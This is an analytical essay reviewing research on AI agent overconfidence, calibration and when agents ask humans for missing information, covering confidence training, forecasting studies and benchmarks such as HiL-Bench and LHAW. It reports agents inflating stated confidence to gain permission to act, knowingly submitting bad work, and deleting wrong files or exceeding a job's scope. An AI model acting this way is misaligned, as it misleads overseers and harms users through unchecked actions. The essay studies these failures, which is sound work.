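Evidence also suggests that right-or-wrong training raises confidence itself. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems for about 120 steps and rewarded only correct final answers. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems. "Positive error" is a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

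| Measure | Token probabilities, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Positive error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that accuracy and positive error rose together when confidence was measured by token probabilities. But ECE fell on that measure, and both ECE and positive error fell for stated confidence. The positive error is also hard to interpret because, after training, it is much larger than the ECE. Under the paper's formula, it can't be larger, because it adds up only some of the same terms. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident cases.

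The fall in AUROC, almost to chance for stated confidence, is a worse problem for a rule that decides when an agent should ask, because changing the rule's threshold cannot fix it.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that right-or-wrong training leads to overconfidence, but it shows only that a model can end up putting all its probability on a single correct solution. They claim that every optimal model does this, yet a model that spreads its probability over several correct solutions earns exactly the same reward. The training method suggests a simpler reason for overconfidence. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all eight are wrong, they get the same score, so training does nothing to discourage a confident mistake on a problem the model can't solve.

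Training can raise accuracy without making a model overconfident. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the model's stated confidence separately from its answer, the model reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128.

### Rating one's own answer

An agent that rates its planned action is judging its own output. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open-weight models by showing them the same question and answer in two formats. One prompt presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply, and the other included it in the user's message. The paper measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer being true, as a stated percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

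Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 15.8 points for the probability, 18.1 for the percentage and 26.8 for the phrase. The effect varied widely between models; for the percentage, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B and 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. In GPT-5.2, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures.

The researchers asked about all four options of each question in turn, so the four confidences should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. If the models had mainly been deferring to the user, the totals would have been higher for the user's answers.

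The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining and reduced expected calibration error by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. These figures overstate what an agent would gain, because three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence improved calibration. The average reductions were smaller on maths and free-form questions, between 0.06 and 0.18.

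The request for a percentage also used the words "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. The experiment doesn't show that training creates the bias either, because it didn't compare the two formats in base models. A developer can still try the remedy on an agent by putting the planned deletion in a user message and asking the agent how likely it is that the user wanted it.

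### When a high report earns permission to act

Suppose an asking rule compares the agent's stated confidence with a threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse what training rewards in this situation. Let p be the action's true chance of success and r the agent's report. The payoff is

$$V(r)=-w_C\,(r-p)^2+w_A\,R\,q(r).$$

The first term is the Brier score, leaving out a part that doesn't depend on the report. In the second term, q(r) is the chance of approval and R is the reward for the task. The weight w_C sets how much calibration counts, and w_A sets how much acting without asking counts.

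Lovén and colleagues class RLHF and DPO as methods with no proper scoring term, so nothing in the objective ties the report r to p. They prove that if the reward never falls as the report rises, and increases somewhere above p, the best report is higher than p. The second condition is necessary because a reward that doesn't depend on the report at all would meet the first condition without pushing the report in either direction, and the calibration from pre-training could survive. The bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models is the kind of upward push that meets the second condition.

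Adding a proper score limits the inflation without removing it. With a threshold $r_0$, an agent whose true chance is below the threshold gains by reporting exactly $r_0$ whenever

$$w_A R>w_C\,(r_0-p)^2.$$

With w_C = 1 and a threshold of 90%, an agent with a 70% chance of success loses only 0.04 by reporting 90%, so it will inflate its report if acting without asking is worth more than that. A developer who knows the weights can compensate by raising the threshold. If acting without asking is worth 0.0025, the agent inflates its report by at most 5 points, and a threshold of 95% lets through exactly the actions with a true chance of at least 90%. But if it is worth 0.04, the inflation can reach 20 points, and the threshold would have to be 110%.

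A developer who doesn't know the weights has to measure the inflation from outcomes. By the paper's bound, about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect a 5-point inflation with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of a false negative.

The trilemma in the title is that an agent can't always do all three of sticking to the most useful action, reporting its confidence honestly and acting without asking, if some of the most useful actions have chances below the threshold. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The formula for how much an agent gains by overstating its confidence is more useful to a designer.

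The analysis assumes that the developer fixes the approval rule in advance, that training finds the report with the highest payoff, and that the agent knows p exactly. The last assumption is unrealistic for a language model, and Lovén and colleagues treat it as a simplification. They say their model describes the incentives in training, not what happens inside the agent when it acts.

The result therefore applies only to what an agent reports, since the agent in the proof has a perfectly accurate belief and states a higher number. A real agent might instead report its belief faithfully but be wrong about its chances, and its stated percentage would look the same. To prevent inflated reports, Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic state the confidence, and not rewarding the critic for letting the agent act. Their proof that this works assumes the critic knows p. If the critic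 also takes "old" to mean created long ago, it will faithfully report 99% and approve deleting the invoice template.

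## Agents asked to forecast their own success

An agent often has to decide whether to involve a human before it knows how a task will turn out. To make that decision, it needs to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, which can differ greatly from its confidence in any single answer.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes a fifty-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. But steps are seldom independent, so multiplying the confidences can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose success depends on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. The real chance of finishing the job is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. In the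 file case, the steps also tend to succeed or fail together, because an agent that has misread "old" will list, sort and delete the wrong files. The product also doesn't account for many agents' ability to retry a failed step.

The agent also has to review its own work. That work can look plausible even when it is wrong, and the agent may miss mistakes for the same reasons it made them.

An agent that can accurately forecast its own success still has to judge whether asking would help. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in during a job should depend on whether doing so at that point would change the outcome. If an agent will probably fail because the code is too hard for it, a user who can't program can do little to help.

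### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such forecasts on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100, and the benchmark's tests determined whether each patch worked. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run the tests.

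Before the work, the forecasting agent had only the problem description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the coding agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a second version of the review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
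| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the average forecasts are well above the success rates. Across all the methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%. In the ordinary review of a finished patch, 72% of failed tasks had a forecast of at least 70%. An agent that asked for help only when its forecast was below 70% would not have asked on any of those tasks.

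The forecasts also did little to separate successes from failures. In the reviews after the work, no model's AUROC was above 0.58, and the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude both include 0.5, which is chance.

Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the forecasts, and may have made them worse. All three models had a higher AUROC when forecasting before the work than after it, although none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

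Forecasts made during the work could have been the most useful for deciding when to ask, because the agent still had time to stop, but Claude's falling forecasts did not signal failure. Its average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its success rate. The drop averaged 46 points on successful tasks and 38 on failures, so growing doubt was, if anything, a weak sign that the task was going well. A rule that asked whenever the forecast fell below 50% would have interrupted the user about many tasks that were about to succeed. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints, but with only 22 successes the change could be due to chance.

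Models' bias towards their own answers is unlikely to explain these results. The reviewing agent received the patch as another agent's work, and in a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's. Consulting a second model isn't a substitute for asking a human. If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks before the work began, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

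The sample is big enough to establish the overconfidence, but too small to rank the methods or the models precisely. All the tasks were programming jobs, and a coding agent that can run tests has better evidence than these reviewers had. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also replaced all three models with ones that solve more of such tasks, which would reduce the overconfidence if forecasts stayed the same.

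Newer models do not necessarily forecast better. In an experiment from August 2026, Lin and colleagues followed four models over jobs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the job.

### Contracts that a model can decline

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came closer to testing a rule for when to ask, because their models could decide not to act. They first had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the other two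 families showed no such trend.

Next, they offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned a dollar, a wrong one lost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered. For each contract, the model saw the results of its earlier ones, stated its chance of success, and then accepted or declined.

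Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so the profit came from taking fewer risks, not from picking better contracts. GPT-4.1 accepted offers almost as often as before and roughly broke even. Every model continued to forecast a success rate above 50%, even after failing half the time.

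Barkan and colleagues find that, within each level of accumulated profit, a single cut-off on stated confidence reproduces almost all of the models' decisions to accept or decline a contract. This is some of the most direct evidence that overconfidence makes a model act when it shouldn't, but it has three weaknesses. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and it asked for their confidence and their decision in the same reply, so a link between the two is unsurprising. Barkan and colleagues also chose each cut-off to fit the decisions, and a cut-off of zero perfectly fits a model that accepts every contract, whatever confidence it states.

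The third weakness concerns their claim that the models behave as if they were maximising expected utility. They work out the utility u of each level of wealth w from the cut-off p at that level, by assuming that the model is indifferent there:

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Rearranging gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl(u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr).$$

If one extra dollar raises utility, so does every other dollar, for any cut-offs strictly between 0 and 1. Finding that utility always rises with wealth is therefore no evidence of rationality. The cut-offs do show that the models required better than even odds, so their caution in deciding partly offset the overconfidence in their forecasts.

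In a third experiment, on longer jobs, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, and gave a new forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found growing doubt instead. This may be because they had a separate agent make forecasts from a record of the work, while in this experiment the working agent judged its own progress. The models and tasks also differed. A developer therefore can't treat a change in confidence as a sign of how the work is going without testing the particular set-up.

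### Search results and error messages

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: answering without tools, using a tool as instructed in the prompt, and using a tool after reinforcement learning. They measured its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three.

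| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search raised agents' confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and an agent can mistake a page that shares words with the question for evidence. An agent in the file case might search the company's handbook for "old files", find a page on archiving by creation date, and delete the template with more confidence than before.

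Search was tested only on factual questions and code only on maths, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. The model also wasn't well calibrated when it ran code. On the AIME questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 87%, and its expected calibration error was 0.69. The experiment supports calibrating an agent separately for each kind of job, but not trusting an agent's forecast just because it has run code.

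### What rescaling recovers

A developer with records of past outcomes can rescale an agent's forecasts. Platt scaling goes further than temperature scaling by allowing a shift as well. If s is the original log-odds, the corrected forecast is

$$p'=\sigma(a\,s+b),$$

where σ is the logistic function and the developer fits a and b to past results. Temperature scaling is the case where b = 0 and a = 1/T, with T the temperature.

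Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 to correct the confidence of their early RLHF model. With two options, this turns a confidence of 99% into 86% and one of 99.9% into 94%. An agent that should ask a human when its confidence is below 90% would act in both cases before the correction. Afterwards, it would ask in the first case, because it would now act only if its original confidence were at least 99.6%. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that a single temperature can't undo.

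Temperature scaling can't fix the forecasts in the SWE-bench Pro experiment because it never moves a probability across 50%. It can lower a forecast of 73% towards 50%, but the success rate was 35%. The same limit seems to appear in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), which applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities from an agent's last step. Scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only from 0.686 to 0.436 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The remaining error on that exam is about what one would expect if most answers were wrong and the scaled scores were just above 50%.

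The shift in Platt scaling removes this limit. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted it on the same 100 tasks, which would make an error near zero easy to get. The scaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With that AUROC and a success rate of 35%, nearly all the corrected forecasts would fall between about 23% and 49% if the scores for successes and failures follow two overlapping bell curves.

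The consequences for an asking rule depend on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a human review takes 30 minutes and catches every fault, and a faulty patch wastes 100 minutes if nobody reviews it. The agent should then ask for a review when its forecast of success is below 70%. The three models failed in 216 of their 300 attempts.

| Policy | Minutes over 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Ask if the forecast from the ordinary review is below 70% | at least 17,400 |
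| Ask if the forecast after a search for bugs is below 70% | at least 13,300 |
| Ask every time | 9,000 |
| Ask only about the 216 failures | 6,480 |

The first two figures exclude reviews of successful patches, so the true totals are higher. If rescaling brought every forecast close to the model's success rate, the agents would ask every time. Asking every time would save more than three-quarters of the time a perfect forecaster could save, even though the forecasts would still rank tasks as poorly as before.

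The same correction has the opposite effect on an agent that succeeds 85% of the time. If its ranking were equally weak, nearly all its corrected forecasts would be above 70%, so it would almost never ask. In 100 attempts, its 15 failures would waste 1,500 minutes, while asking about only those 15 would take 450. So weak ranking becomes the greater obstacle as agents improve.

The search for bugs may have helped two of the three models rank successes above failures. It lowered Gemini's forecasts by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though neither model's difference is statistically significant. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by about the same amount on successes and failures (11 and 12 points), which Platt scaling could do without a second review. The search cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

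Zhang and colleagues computed 48 features from the token probabilities of every step, such as how much confidence changed between steps, and fitted a simple statistical model to them. On GPQA, the best version raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71, whereas temperature scaling left it at 0.61. Their method needs token probabilities from the whole run, which several commercial interfaces don't provide.

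### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training can also change the forecast itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, so the model maximizes its expected reward for a given answer by reporting the true probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

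Some proper scores lack this property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, even if it reported its confidence honestly. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained only to be right (62.1% versus 63.0%), but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46 and its AUROC was 0.68 instead of 0.50. Unlike rescaling, this training also improved the ranking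 of answers by confidence.

The same reward worked less well when Xuan and colleagues used it on a 3-billion-parameter model with a search tool. On Natural Questions, the calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.091 and the AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.941, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under this reward, any answer stated with zero confidence scores 0, whether it is right or wrong. The model probably learned to give many wrong answers with near-zero confidence, which made them easy to distinguish from the right ones. Mathematically, the reward guarantees only that the best possible policy loses no accuracy, and training may not find that policy.

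Their own reward gives at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. It kept accuracy at 45.5% and improved calibration error (0.303) and AUROC (0.699) more modestly. They report that it beats temperature scaling, but they set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it, so the comparison understates how much rescaling can improve calibration.

Both experiments scored confidence in an answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) instead scored the agent's forecast at every step against whether the whole task succeeded. The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In each round of training it attempted the same task six times, and its forecast at each step earned a Brier reward based on whether that attempt succeeded.

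Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the drop came from learning that attempts usually failed. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

The success rate among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident is better evidence that its confidence is a useful signal. That rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, when about 20% of attempts succeeded overall. The agent got better at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A similar agent in another text game, TextWorld, did get better at this in the first few steps.

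An agent that can predict which kinds of task it often fails could use those predictions to decide whether to consult someone before starting. To stop partway through a job, it would need to recognize that the current attempt has gone wrong. For example, an agent asked to clean up files might learn that such requests often end badly and still not notice that this one has.

In their main experiments, neither Hathidara nor Damani and colleagues measured whether the model asked for help. Hathidara presents the forecast as a way to decide when to hand over to a human, but tests it by calculating how often the agent succeeds on the steps or tasks where it is most confident. Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs the model needed, but gave it nobody to ask for them. Both rewarded the model for success and for an accurate forecast, but not for stopping, so an agent trained this way could correctly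 forecast a 10% chance of success and carry on.

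## Agents given incomplete tasks and a chance to ask

The forecasting experiments recorded what agents expected to happen, but mostly gave them nobody to consult. Other researchers directly test whether agents ask for missing information. They take a task that agents can already do, remove information it depends on, and give the agents a way to ask for it.

In the file case, the complete request might be "delete every file that nobody has opened since January", and the incomplete one "delete the old files". A simulated user, usually another language model, is given the missing rule and reveals it if the agent asks. Researchers count how many questions target the missing rule, how many don't, and how many tasks the agent completes. They usually run the complete request too, because an agent that fails even with full information has a problem that asking wouldn't solve. Some also run the incomplete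 request with nobody to ask, to check that the agent can't succeed by guessing.

### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, is the most carefully built test of this sort. It starts from 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could already handle. Specialists then introduced three to five problems into each by removing details, making them ambiguous or contradicting them. Of the 1,131 problems, 42% are missing details, as when a question asks about "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California that names schools in southern California.

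Each gap had to fit its task and be plausible in real work, and a wrong answer had to spoil the result. Each gap also needed a single exact answer that the agent could not guess, find in its files or infer from the answer to another gap. The team rejected gaps with common defaults, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess them. Human reviewers went over every task five or six times. The team kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time when they could not ask anyone, and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the answers.

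An open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the human. It compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a comparison with human judges, 97% of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. It is stricter than most colleagues would be, since it rejects broad questions and fills at most one gap per question. According to Scale Labs' score page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agents that a knowledgeable human is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve themselves.

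Precision P is the share of an agent's questions that target a gap, and recall R is the share of gaps it asks about. The main score, Ask-F1, combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. In the pass rates below, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

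| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
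| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask for missing information. But the pass rates understate how often models asked, because an agent must close every gap in a task to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would close all four in 14% of attempts, and would succeed at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% it achieved, so missing about four gaps in ten could account for most of its fall from 90.7% when it didn't have to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex missed six gaps in seven, and its 5.3% pass rate is roughly what models achieve with nobody to ask.

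Ask-F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, regardless of the stakes. On database questions, Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.0. Gemini's 5.6 extra questions closed about 1.8 more gaps, or about one for every three questions. The extra questions are worth asking if a missed gap wastes more than three times as long as a question takes, and in these tasks a missed gap ruins the whole result.

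Agents can discover most of the gaps only while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database question and ask about it, but couldn't look at the database or its documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that decides whether to ask only once, before it starts, would therefore miss most of these gaps. In one task, the database has seven similar rating columns and nothing to show which is the "overall" rating. An agent that hasn't opened the database has no reason to think "overall" is ambiguous. Its confidence becomes a mistake only when it has seen the seven columns and picks one without asking.

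### Failing to notice a gap, or noticing it and going ahead

When an agent is asked to delete "old" files, HiL-Bench counts a missed question whether the agent never considers a second meaning of "old" or notes in its reasoning that the word is unclear but deletes the files anyway. Overconfidence explains only the first case.

Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 records of failed runs. On database questions, 76% to 89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs that the models applied consistently. The models seldom detected that anything was missing, and being able to ask a human hardly changed this pattern. In one run, the documentation stated that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 still matched "stable economic conditions" to that column and ran its query.

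Claude Opus 4.6 more often showed awareness of the problem. Trinh and colleagues call a run an "alignment failure" if the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly handed in bad work. In 45% of Claude's alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so only the GPT pattern looks like overconfidence. The researchers conclude that detecting uncertainty and acting on it are separate skills.

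The distinction is sound, but these figures are weak evidence about which model has which problem. The 45% is nine records out of 20, from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight out of 20, compared with 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 out of 35 for Gemini. All three sometimes submitted work despite clear signs that it was wrong, and the counts are too small to rank them. But when Trinh and colleagues read records themselves, they found that only Claude stated outright that a database task was infeasible.

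The classification also depends on Claude Sonnet 4's judgement. Its labels changed little when it repeated the job, and the researchers spot-checked them, but they don't report how often the labels matched those people would give. The label "wrong belief" also doesn't record how strongly a model held the belief. A model that was 55% sure it had the right column and used it would get the same label as one that was certain.

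An agent's final message sometimes gives better evidence of whether it noticed the missing information. *EA-Bench* (2026) describes a camping purchase that depended on whether to count supplies promised by a friend, Sam. GPT-5.5 ordered four sleeping pads and reported that it had not counted Sam's "conditional pad pledge". In another task, OpenAI's Astra needed to know whether a revised figure had been accepted, and it reported that it had excluded the "pending" revision. Both models had noticed the open question and settled it themselves. Both passed the same tasks when they had full information. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common this behavior is.

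*AgentHabit* (2026) has categories that would let researchers count such cases. It distinguishes agents that ask and wait, agents that go ahead and state their assumptions, and agents that go ahead and treat a guess as fact. A stated assumption is good evidence that the agent noticed the gap, but an agent that treats a guess as fact may or may not have noticed it.

None of the experiments in this section changes an agent's confidence to see whether that affects how often it asks, and most don't measure confidence at all, so they can't establish that overconfidence causes missed questions. Some keep the model the same and change something else, such as the instructions or the apparent burden on the user. If such a change makes an agent ask much more, fixed overconfidence in the model can't be the whole explanation.

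### The same model with other instructions and software

People normally use a model through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, runs its tools and passes on its messages. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up study, ran HiL-Bench tasks in several harnesses, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. With the default settings, the agents asked few questions, and Claude Code passed 3% of tasks and Codex 7%. The agents asked so little partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to doing the work.

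The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, and a new tool for asking. With the version that worked best for each agent, Codex passed 53% of tasks and Claude Code 15%. Codex responded most to an instruction that it had to ask or it would fail, which raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. The same instruction added only 0.9 questions per attempt for Claude Code. Claude Code improved more when the researchers deleted a clause that let it skip a question if it believed the answer was in the code.

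GPT-5.5 was the same model before and after the change, and it had to close every gap to pass, so it must have been able to find many of the gaps it skipped by default. The instruction may have made it look harder for gaps or ask about doubts it already had, and the results fit both explanations. Claude Code's behaviour looks more like overconfidence. HiL-Bench leaves no answers in the code, so whenever the agent skipped a gap because it believed the code would settle it, it was wrong.

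In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a note about the user's availability had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 300 attempts at incomplete tool-use tasks under each version of the note.

| What the note told the agent about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress score from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
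| very busy, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |

Decision theory predicts that an agent will ask fewer questions when each one is a greater burden, even if its confidence stays the same. The smaller gain shows that some of the questions it dropped would have helped. However, the notes also gave the agent instructions in addition to describing the user. One told it not to guess, and another told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so part of the effect comes from the agent following those instructions.

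In a larger experiment, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with one complete and six incomplete versions, for 20,160 runs in all. The rate at which agents asked varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). But nearly all of the spread between harnesses comes from one of them, NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. So a harness can nearly triple how often agents ask, but the experiment doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

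### Which gaps prompt a question

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the researchers estimated what answers would have been worth. They took every run in which the agent asked and replaced its result with the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete task. The estimated gain is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,(F-J)\bigr],$$

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with full information. This assumes that one question would bring out everything the user had left unsaid.

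The gain was 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, 6.6 when it was vague and 3.2 when a restriction was missing. Dividing these gains by F, which averaged 76.5%, gives a rough estimate of how often agents asked. If the runs with a question would otherwise have failed, agents asked in about 31% of runs with a missing goal, 9% with a vague goal and 4% with a missing restriction.

Agents thus seem to notice a missing goal more readily than a vague one. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail sometimes made them notice the gap. "Delete the old files" has the vague word "old" in place of a rule for which files to delete, so agents may be especially likely to miss the problem. A missing restriction is even harder to notice. An agent that never learns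 that a folder is off limits has nothing to be unsure about, so the 4% is weak evidence about its calibration.

Agents seem to respond less to the stakes than they should. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents maintenance jobs such as deleting branches of a code repository or clearing out build files. They varied whether the instructions gave an exact name or a phrase like "the old one", and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to systems that other people relied on. In each of five combinations of model and harness, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted touched the wrong thing or did more than the job required. Signs of greater danger barely made the agents less likely to act. An agent that follows the threshold 1 − c/L asks more as the possible loss L grows, even if it is moderately overconfident, so these agents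 were either almost certain of their guesses or giving little weight to the loss.

Models also differ in how often they ask, and the differences don't carry over from one test to another. The table shows the share of attempts in which four of the models in *LHAW* asked at least one question.

| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
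| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

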